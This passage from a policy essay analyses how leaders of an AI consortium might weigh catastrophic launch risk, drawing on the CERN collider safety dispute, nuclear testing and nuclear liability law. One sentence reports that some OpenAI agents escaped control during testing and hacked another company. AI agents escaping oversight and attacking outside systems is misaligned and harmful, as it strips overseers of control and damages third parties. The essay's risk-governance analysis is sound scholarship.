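Other people hold similar views. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the claim that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pandemic, because after a pandemic Earth would have too little time left to produce anything more meaningful. Bengio and colleagues write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that some people want humanity replaced by more intelligent AI.

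The belief that AI systems would be worthy successors to humanity would not comfort a purely selfish leader, who would still die. It matters most to people who care about what happens after their deaths. Concern for the distant future usually favours waiting, but it could favour a launch if a leader thought AI systems would make better use of that future than people would.

### Little time left

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should ban superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing will kill everyone now alive. A leader who thought this way would see less to lose from a failed launch and much more to gain from a successful one.

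Suppose a leader has 15 years left to live on average, counts only that life, and expects a safe launch to extend it enormously. The leader's yearly chance of dying is 1/15, or 6.7%. If the risk of launching falls by 10% a year, the timing rule is to launch once that risk reaches 6.7/(6.7 + 10), or 40%. With a starting risk of 50%, this leader would wait about two years, while a planner guarding humanity would wait 39 years.

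The 40% limit depends on two generous assumptions. The first is a 7% chance of dying in the next year. A 70-year-old man in a rich country has about 15 years left, but his chance of dying in the next year is nearer 2%. That would lower the limit to about 17%, though it would rise as he aged. The second assumption is that AI would give him centuries more life. If he expected only five extra years, Bostrom's fuller formula would lower the limit from 40% to 10%, even with the 7% death rate.

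Curiosity can also add to what decision-makers stand to gain. At a launch event for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune (2025)). This passing remark is poor evidence of how he would act if the decision were his alone.

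### Faith in an afterlife

A leader who expects life after death may think they have less to lose in a catastrophe. If death were only a tenth as bad, the loss in the table would fall from 90 to 9, and a leader who wanted wealth or power from AI would accept a risk of up to 53%. But if the gain were longer life on Earth, an afterlife would reduce its value by the same factor. The leader would then gain 1 or lose 9, and the highest acceptable risk would still be 10%.

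Someone convinced that God would never allow humanity to end would put the probability of extinction at zero, whatever the engineers reported. But a believer might also expect God to hold them responsible for eight billion deaths.

Bostrom leaves theology out of his model as too "arcane", and notes that including it might make life expectancy infinite with or without AGI. Comparing two infinite lifespans gives no limit. The effect of faith on AI decisions is speculative, because none of the AI leaders quoted above appealed to it in those remarks.

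### How profit changes an estimate

People may also adopt a convenient belief because they stand to gain from a risk. Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2025), in *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, tested this with 286 people in a Berlin laboratory. In each round, investors had €8 and saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds. An investment would earn 75% if most of the dots were red and lose everything if most were blue. They estimated the chance of success and then decided how much to invest.

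When investors bore the whole loss, they invested 29% of their money on average and put the chance of success at 45%. When another participant bore three-quarters of the loss, they invested 43% and put the chance at 50%, although the grids contained the same information. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues attribute more than a third of the extra investment to this greater optimism. Neither paying people for accurate estimates nor spreading the losses over many participants made a detectable difference.

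In another version, investors bore a quarter of the loss and the rest fell on nobody. Surprisingly, they invested less than when a loss would hurt someone else. The researchers' explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, so when a gamble could hurt someone, they persuade themselves that it will succeed. But when investors knew the exact odds, they risked less if a failure would harm another person.

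Half of the grids pointed to success, so the more hopeful average estimate of 50% was correct. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs shift with incentives, but not that the shift always makes them less accurate. The shift was also fairly small, lowering the estimated chance of failure by about a tenth, from 55% to 50%. A similar proportional bias would lower an estimated launch risk from 11% to 10%, which would matter only in a close decision.

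The bias could be larger for AI, because the evidence is much vaguer than a picture of dots. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, let people choose between a fairly equal division of money and a selfish one that left the other person's payment to a lottery. When the lottery's odds were unclear, people chose the selfish option more often and overestimated what the other person would receive. This effect disappeared when they had to stick to the view of unclear odds they had formed before they could gain from it. A consortium could commit to a method of estimating risk before it has a valuable system to launch.

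Developers face the same temptation when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that they may try to show that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is.

Having their own money at stake doesn't reliably keep people from wishful thinking. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues cite research showing that finance professionals who packaged mortgages into securities increased their own exposure to the housing market shortly before the 2007–08 crash. They apparently believed in the boom they were helping to create. A consortium's leaders could likewise underestimate a risk to their own lives.

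### The Faust parameter

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2% (Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*).

Some readers took this as Aaronson's estimate of the danger, so he explained the difference the next month in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He thought the actual probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%. He favoured continuing with "extreme caution". In 2025, after reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he concluded that governments needed to be more careful.

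One reader of Häggström's newsletter said he would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk for the benefits of superintelligence and would seriously consider 20%. Häggström answered that most people would reject this trade-off and that developers should at least ask them. Neither man's answer shows what the public thinks, and the reader's wide range suggests people may not have a firm limit.

Public concern about extinction doesn't necessarily create political pressure. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because voters may expect the danger to be distant or think that politicians can't prevent it. But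 a leader who discounted the risk would still face little pressure from voters like these.

### Fear, duty and nine governments

Beliefs can also give decision-makers more to lose. When a reader seemed resigned to humanity's end, Aaronson replied that he had two children and an obligation "not to roll over and die without a fight". A leader who thought causing humanity's extinction was twice as bad as losing 90 would accept only a 5% risk instead of 10%.

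Experience can also make people more fearful. After some of OpenAI's agents escaped control during testing and hacked another company, Altman said in September 2026 that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on safety to set the pace from then on (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026)). This was a prediction, not a commitment, but it suggests that a frightening accident can change what a developer will say in public.

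Concern for their legacy could make leaders more or less cautious. They don't want to be remembered for a catastrophe, but a leader may want credit for a successful launch and have to leave office before it is safe. If a leader expected to stay in power for four more years on average and cared only about presiding over a safe launch, the timing rule would give a limit of 71%.

A committee would dilute one leader's unusual views. If one of nine governments accepted a 40% risk and the other eight accepted 10%, their average limit would be 13%, and a majority vote would keep it at 10%. Voting would not protect against a belief that most of the governments shared. Their leaders might be of similar age, listen to the same scientists and hope for the same medical treatments. If all nine relied on a safety case from the company they hired to build the system, they would in effect be using that company's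 estimate of the risk.

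## What happened when other bodies took risks on behalf of the whole world?

CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is an international consortium that has had to judge a supposed danger to everyone on Earth. In 2008, when it was owned by twenty European states, it was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring built to collide protons at seven times the energy that its nearest rival, outside Chicago, could reach. A few critics feared that the collisions would create something that could destroy the planet, and CERN relied mainly on its own physicists to decide whether they were right.

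### From strangelets to black holes

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a legal scholar's history of the dispute, traces the fear to an American collider. In 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it wouldn't, but that it might make strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the usual kinds. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert whatever it touched into more strange matter until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible". Brookhaven's director asked a panel of four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate, and they reached the same conclusion.

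Concern about black holes returned in 2001, when theorists calculated that the LHC might produce one every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. CERN asked six scientists, one of them its own employee, to study the danger. Their 2003 report concluded that the tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which most physicists believe in but nobody has observed. A year later William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. Unruh told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for them not to evaporate. But CERN now needed a safety argument that would hold even if they didn't.

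*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) provided a safety assessment of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. The fifth was at an institute in Moscow, though Johnson notes that the first version listed him at CERN too.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than any LHC collision. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> of these have struck the Earth since it formed, about as many collisions as 100,000 complete LHC programmes would produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should already have destroyed the Earth.

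The argument has a gap, however, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's speed and might pass through the Earth without harming it. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so a black hole could be slow enough to stay. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five authors, and Steven Giddings of the University of California looked for objects dense enough to stop the fast ones, and chose white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compressed remains of dead stars. If stable black holes of the dangerous kind existed, cosmic rays would have produced them in these stars and the stars would have been destroyed long ago. Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs that are old, dense and weakly magnetic enough to rule this out. In the remaining scenarios, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would destroy the Earth first.

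For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues used measurements from RHIC, which had been running since 2000. Its collisions reached more than a trillion degrees, which would melt a strangelet as it formed, and the LHC's collisions would be at least as hot.

### Who checked CERN's work

CERN's governing council, on which every member state has one vote, asked its Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five physicists who did the detailed review, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The full committee, which CERN describes as 20 independent external scientists, endorsed the result. Journals also accepted the underlying papers after peer review.

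This was more scrutiny than most laboratories would arrange, but all the reviewers were physicists, and CERN or its council had chosen most of them. Johnson points out that the conclusion became more certain as it moved up the organisation, although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance", Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger", and the committee excluded "any possibility" of danger. He compares the review to a drug company asking its own staff to certify a new medicine.

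Outside critics got less attention. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs, and suggested raising the LHC's energy in small steps. Giddings and Mangano replied to another of his arguments within three weeks, but by late 2009 they had not answered this one. John Ellis told CERN staff that "the best answer" to the doubters was to get the machine working. Running it could end the argument without showing who was right, because a slow-growing black hole would give no early sign.

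People who went to court to stop the LHC never got a ruling on the physics. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing to order a halt and gave no reasons. Germany's constitutional court turned down a woman who wanted her government to use its vote at CERN against the experiment. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed a suit by Wagner and another man for lack of jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding that Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm" and that the US government didn't control the LHC, according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). An AI consortium founded by treaty might well have the same immunity as CERN.

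### How small a risk is small enough?

The physicist Adrian Kent objects to how his colleagues decided what would count as safe, though he accepts that the true risk from these colliders may be zero. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examines two 1999 papers on RHIC that used astronomical evidence to set an upper bound on the chance of disaster. One of them, by three theorists at CERN, gave a main bound of 1 in 50 million over the machine's ten-year life. With six billion people alive, a risk of that size equals 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

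Brookhaven's own panel at first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000, equivalent to 600,000 expected deaths, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the panel removed the remark, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and stressed that the theoretical arguments were convincing enough without the bound. Kent thinks that position may be defensible, but it wasn't the case the panel had first made in public. He understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

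For comparison, Kent looks at British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. He suggests 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> if future generations count equally. The first limit is about a million times lower than the yearly chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and Kent concedes that both limits leave out the benefits of research. More practically, he proposes agreeing on a limit well before an experiment is ready and having people with no stake in the experiment check whether it meets the limit.

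The Manhattan Project offers a rough precedent. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have called off the test if the chance had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made up the number. Even if he had, it was still a limit on acceptable risk, and CERN never published one.

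The American judge Richard Posner complained that nobody had compared RHIC's benefits with its risks, so he tried it himself. He put the benefits at $2.1 billion over ten years and the costs at $1.7 billion. He guessed that the yearly chance of extinction was 1 in 10 million and valued the loss of humanity at $500 trillion after discounting. Over ten years, that risk has an expected cost of $500 million, which turns a net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. Johnson shows that this result depends heavily on Posner's assumptions. With slightly higher benefits and a value of $35,000 per life instead of Posner's $50,000, RHIC comes out $1.1 billion ahead.

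Posner's figures imply an acceptable risk of about 1 in 1.25 million over the ten years. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, and counting only the six billion people then alive, the acceptable risk would be about 1 in 150 million. Either limit would be easy to meet if the physicists were right, so the decision depended almost entirely on how much to trust them. Posner wanted Congress to consider a federal board that could forbid experiments posing "an undue risk to human survival", according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

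### When the safety argument might be wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

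Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Serious flaws in published research are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal checked its papers as closely as the leading journals do. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected calculation still gave a risk below one in a trillion a year.

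Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths, and the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, and wanted people from outside physics to help with further analysis before the LHC went ahead.

A physicist could reply that a mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need extra dimensions of the right size, black holes would have to be stable and electrically neutral, contrary to established theory, and the survival of the eight white dwarfs would need another explanation. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining separate arguments, so that if one fails, another can still hold. A figure far below 0.15% seems reasonable, but it is still a judgement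 that CERN didn't set out for anyone to check.

The LHC has run for years at close to its full energy, and physicists have found the Higgs boson but no black holes. Otto Rössler, one of the critics, had calculated that the world might end a little over five years after full-energy collisions began, and that date has passed. The physicists were very probably right about the risk, but their critics had a reasonable objection to the procedure. Better checks would have added little burden. An electrical fault in September 2008 delayed the first collisions by more than a year, which was long enough for an outside review.

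### Fallout on other people's islands

Ord and colleagues cite Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, as one example of a failed model. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react, and the yield was 15. Fallout fell on inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

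The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, as Just Security notes, so it had a formal duty to the people it exposed. Between 1946 and 1958 it tested 67 nuclear devices there, with a total yield of about 108 megatons. Its open-air tests in Nevada totaled about one megaton. Remoteness was a sensible reason to choose the Pacific, but it also kept the largest explosions away from American voters.

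France made a similar choice when it set off 41 atmospheric nuclear tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, according to *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (2021). The Polynesians were French citizens, which suggests that belonging to the state that takes a risk doesn't guarantee much protection to people far from its capital.

Most of the deaths probably happened elsewhere, because fallout from large explosions spreads around the world. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* estimates at least two million additional cancer deaths. With other diseases included, the total is at least four million premature deaths, according to eNCA's *'They poisoned us'*. Estimates like these usually assume that even a tiny dose does proportionate harm. If very small doses are harmless,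 the true number is much lower.

Leaders at the time had heard similar figures. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated in the 1950s that each megaton would eventually kill about 10,000 people. By the end of 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded 409 megatons in the atmosphere, enough to kill about four million people at Sakharov's rate. When Sakharov argued against further tests, Nikita Khrushchev replied that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov.

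### Why the tests went underground

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, and people around the world had been protesting for years. Fallout was also reaching the testing countries' own citizens, and American researchers were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The treaty still allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. It removed most of the harm to outsiders but required only a modest sacrifice from the three countries, since they could continue their weapons programmes.

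France didn't sign the 1963 test ban treaty. Its fallout landed mainly in the southern hemisphere, far from Paris, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and carried on testing. In 1974, after French leaders had publicly promised to move the tests underground, the court held that the promise was binding and that nothing remained to decide. The two countries got what they wanted without a ruling on whether the tests had been lawful. Although both were rich and well connected, this took until eleven years after the treaty.

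Compensation for nuclear testing came later and fell far short of the claims. In 1986 the United States gave the Marshall Islands a $150 million fund as a final settlement. A tribunal set up under the agreement awarded more than $2 billion, most of which it could never pay. France did not pass a general compensation law until 2010. The law presumes that the tests caused certain cancers in people who had been in the affected areas, yet in its first years the claims committee rejected nearly every claim.

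### How far the comparison goes

The arms race explains much of this behaviour, but not all of it. The United States moved 167 islanders off Bikini Atoll and held its first tests there in 1946, three years before any other country had a bomb. It expected a Soviet rival eventually, so the arms race may have played some part even then.

CERN resembles an AI consortium more closely in structure but much less in its stakes. It had no military reason to hurry and no fortune to gain, and the danger was so remote that a careful body and a careless one would probably have made the same decision. This is good evidence that a consortium may review its own risk without first setting a limit on acceptable risk. It doesn't show whether CERN's members would have given up a $10 billion machine if the reviewers had found a 5% chance of disaster.

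For an AI consortium, the danger would be larger and the prize far larger. It would also have no equivalent of cosmic rays to show that similar events had already happened naturally without harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the usual objection to worrying about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

Suppose a consortium's safety case puts the risk of a launch at 0.1%, but there is a 20% chance that the case is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the overall risk is about 2.1%. That is slightly more than the world as a whole would accept in the earlier example, but well below the members' limit of 10%. The members could therefore discover that their safety case understated the danger twentyfold and still have no selfish reason to stop.

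## Would liability make a consortium pay for harm abroad?

When members have no selfish reason to stop, a law could give them one by making them pay for the damage they do to others. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will weigh all of it, even if it doesn't care about the victims.

In the running example, members would gain 10 from a launch or lose 90 in a catastrophe, and outsiders would gain 10 or lose 910. If members had to compensate outsiders in full, they would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 90, and the highest risk they would accept would fall from 10% to about 1%.

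This is stricter than the 2% limit that suits the world as a whole, because members would pay for all the harm to outsiders but earn nothing from outsiders' benefits. If they could charge outsiders for those benefits, their limit would also be 2%. If they couldn't, making them pay for only 45% of outsiders' losses would bring the limit to 2%.

Many liability laws set a maximum payment. If a disaster does damage L to outsiders and the developer never pays more than K, the developer gives outsiders' losses a weight of only K/L. With a cap of 91 in the example, the weight is a tenth and the members' limit is about 5%. A cap also removes any reward for making a disaster smaller. A developer with a $1 billion cap saves nothing by halving the damage from $80 billion to $40 billion, although it still has some reason to make the disaster less likely. The developer's wealth also acts as a cap, because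 a company can't pay more than it has, even if it is liable for more.

### What nuclear operators owe

Nuclear power is the best precedent because governments wanted the technology, private insurers couldn't cover the worst accidents, and fallout crosses borders. Several overlapping systems now deal with the damage.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Brussels Convention of 1963 cover much of western Europe. Under the amended versions, in force since January 2022, a nuclear operator must normally be liable for at least €700 million. Its government then brings the total to €1.2 billion, and all member states together add another €300 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

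The Vienna Convention of 1963 has a wider membership, including Russia, Brazil and Ukraine. It lets a country limit an operator's liability to the value of about 143,000 ounces of gold, which was $5 million in 1963. A 1997 revision raised the minimum to 300 million special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40, but many members haven't ratified it.

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), in force since 2015, is open to countries whether or not they belong to the other two systems. Each member makes 300 million SDR available domestically, and a shared fund would currently add about 118 million SDR. Britain joined on 1 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies*.

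The United States has its own law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay anything beyond that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

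No nuclear liability treaty binds all nine of MacAskill's proposed founders. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain belong to the CSC, while Germany, the Netherlands and Britain belong to the Paris and Brussels conventions. Australia has signed the CSC but not ratified it, and South Korea and New Zealand belong to none of these treaties.

The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* lists the principles that most of these systems share. The table also gives the usual caps and time limits.

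| Rule | What it means | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault | Victims |
| Channelling | Only the operator is liable, even if a supplier's part failed | Suppliers, though victims also get one clear defendant |
| Cap | The operator pays no more than a fixed sum | Operators and their investors |
| Time limit | Under the revised treaties, claims expire after 30 years for death and injury and 10 years for other damage | Operators and insurers |
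| Single court | Only courts in the country of the accident hear claims | Operators, and victims who live there |

A lawsuit by American sailors shows how the last of these rules can affect foreigners. The sailors had joined relief work off Japan after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They sued in California, naming TEPCO, which owned the plant, and General Electric, which had designed its reactors. American courts eventually dismissed the case, holding that Japanese law applied and that it made only the operator liable. That left the sailors to pursue TEPCO in Japan.

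Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act argue that victims get a guaranteed and fairly quick payment in exchange for the cap on liability. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That was far below the cap. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

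### A lower limit for damage abroad

Nuclear law generally forbids discrimination by nationality, so a Kenyan living in Helsinki has the same claim as a Finn. But the compensation available can depend on where the damage happens. A Finnish operator's liability is unlimited for damage in Finland but capped at €1.2 billion for damage elsewhere. Liability for the US Department of Energy's nuclear activities is capped at $16.59 billion for accidents inside the United States and $2 billion for accidents outside it.

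Sweden is more generous, making its nuclear operators liable without limit for damage in the Nordic countries and in any state without nuclear installations of its own. For damage in other states, it offers the same compensation that those states would offer for damage in Sweden. Reciprocity works between countries that could contaminate each other, but outsiders would have nothing comparable to offer a consortium.

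India tried to make foreign suppliers share the cost of nuclear accidents. In 1984 a gas leak at an American-controlled pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people, and the plant's parent company, Union Carbide, later settled for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had demanded. With Bhopal in mind, India's parliament passed a nuclear liability law in 2010 that let an operator recover compensation from a supplier of defective equipment. Foreign suppliers considered the risk commercially unviable, and an insurance pool created in 2015 did not change their minds, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*.

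The government introduced a replacement, the SHANTI Bill, on 15 December 2025 (Toppo 2025, *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*). It became law five days later (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). The Act doubled the liability cap for operators of the largest plants to 30 billion rupees, with the government covering the rest up to 300 million SDR, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). But an operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or the supplier meant to cause damage. Operators also owe nothing for accidents caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster (Mondaq, *SHANTI Act 2025 key reforms and liability framework*).

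The suppliers got what they wanted because India needed their reactors and they could stay out of its market. A consortium with the world's only advanced AI would have even more power to demand immunity from countries that wanted to use it.

### The caps against the cost of Fukushima

Japan's auditors reported in November 2026 that TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation by the end of March, according to *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. TEPCO expects the total to reach ¥13.76 trillion, or about $87 billion at the exchange rate used in World Nuclear News' *JAIF estimates economic impact from nuclear power plants* (2026). The total covers payments to victims, decontamination and storage of contaminated soil, but not dismantling the plant, which will cost at least another ¥5.83 trillion.

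The next table compares the caps with the $87 billion. The last column applies the same share of coverage to outsiders' losses in the AI example. It includes public money as well as the operator's, because a consortium's owners would be governments. Currency conversions are approximate.

| Money available for one accident | Share of Fukushima compensation | Members' acceptable risk with the same coverage |
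|---|---|---|
| United States, $16.3 billion | 19% | 3.7% |
| Paris and Brussels conventions, €1.5 billion | 2% | 8.5% |
| CSC, 418 million SDR | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| India, 300 million SDR | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| Full compensation | 100% | 1% |

The American law looks much better than the others, especially for an accident like Fukushima, which involved three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the law's limit for such an accident would be $47.8 billion, or 55% of the Japanese total. Coverage on that scale would lower the members' limit in the example to 1.7%.

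But the American operator that caused the accident would pay very little of the money. Beyond its insurance, the owner of a single damaged reactor would owe about $166 million, or 0.2% of the Fukushima total. The owner of each undamaged reactor would owe the same amount. Sharing the bill has the benefit of giving operators a reason to watch each other, but a consortium without rivals would have no other operators to share its bill or watch it.

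Caps also go out of date. Reuters' *Japan doubles Fukushima disaster-related cost to 21.5 trillion yen* (2016) reports that the official cost estimate for the whole disaster, including decommissioning, nearly doubled in three years. The estimate for compensation alone has risen another 12% since 2021, and the auditors expect it to keep rising.

Removing the cap on liability doesn't solve the problem, because an operator may still be unable to pay. Japan has never capped TEPCO's liability, but its law requires financial security of only ¥120 billion for a large plant, less than 1% of the expected compensation. TEPCO couldn't have paid the rest, so the state has provided ¥11.5 trillion through a special fund.

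The auditors calculate that the state will get its money back in the 2050 financial year at the earliest. If TEPCO's share price and special contributions stay at recent levels, recovery will take until 2065. In the 2050 case, TEPCO's contributions would supply only a third of the ¥15.4 trillion that the auditors assume the state must recover. Much of the rest would come from other nuclear companies and from selling the state's shares in TEPCO. Taxpayers cover the interest, which the calculation leaves out.

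### Chernobyl and a fallen satellite

In 1986 the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention. Fallout from Chernobyl ruined crops and contaminated livestock across Europe, and the Soviet government paid foreign victims nothing. Several countries reserved the right to claim compensation, but none made a formal claim. West Germany compensated its own farmers. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms, paid the farmers from public funds, and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

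Governments with their own reactors may also have been reluctant to set a precedent. Most of the countries best placed to bring a claim against a consortium would be its owners.

Five years before Chernobyl, the Soviet government had agreed to pay for a much smaller accident. In January 1978 its nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, thinly populated area. Both countries had joined the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state strictly liable, without a cap, for damage on the ground caused by space objects it launches. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability.

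Even under an uncapped treaty, the victim recovered half its claim and about a fifth of its costs. This is one small case between two governments that were nearly equal in law, if not in power, and the victim still did better than foreign farmers did after Chernobyl. Only a state can bring a claim under the convention, usually within a year. If talks fail, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that.

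The convention also covers international organisations that accept its rules, as the European Space Agency has. The organisation and any members that have joined the convention are then liable together, and each can owe the full amount. Victims' governments must ask the organisation first, but they can turn to those members if it hasn't paid within six months of the amount being settled. An AI treaty could copy this rule for a consortium almost word for word.

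### Suing an international organisation

Without such a rule, outsiders might have nobody to sue. In October 2010, United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti when poor sanitation at their base contaminated a river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and sickened about 800,000.

Victims asked the UN for compensation, and in 2013 it rejected their claims as "not receivable". They then sued in New York. The UN has immunity under a 1946 convention, which also requires it to provide another way to settle private claims. The victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by providing none. An appeals court disagreed in 2016, holding that immunity does not depend on the UN meeting that requirement. The UN apologised later that year and announced a $400 million programme for Haiti, but member states contributed only a small fraction of the money.

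The UN has a better reason for immunity than a consortium would, because it works in countries whose governments and courts may be hostile, and its peacekeepers were in Haiti to help. But a consortium's founders would probably still want immunity like CERN's, if only to keep a single national court from seizing its models or halting its work.

Creditors may also be unable to recover an organisation's debts from its members. The International Tin Council, through which governments tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the member states were not liable for its debts. The members later settled for £182.5 million.

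Immunity isn't always absolute. In 2019 the US Supreme Court let Indian fishermen and farmers continue their suit against the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, over a power plant it had financed. The court held that under American law such organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The case still failed, because lower courts found that the conduct the suit was based on had taken place in India.

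The companies that a consortium hired might be protected too. The US Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, although it can fine most of them for safety violations. An AI company could demand the same coverage before joining.

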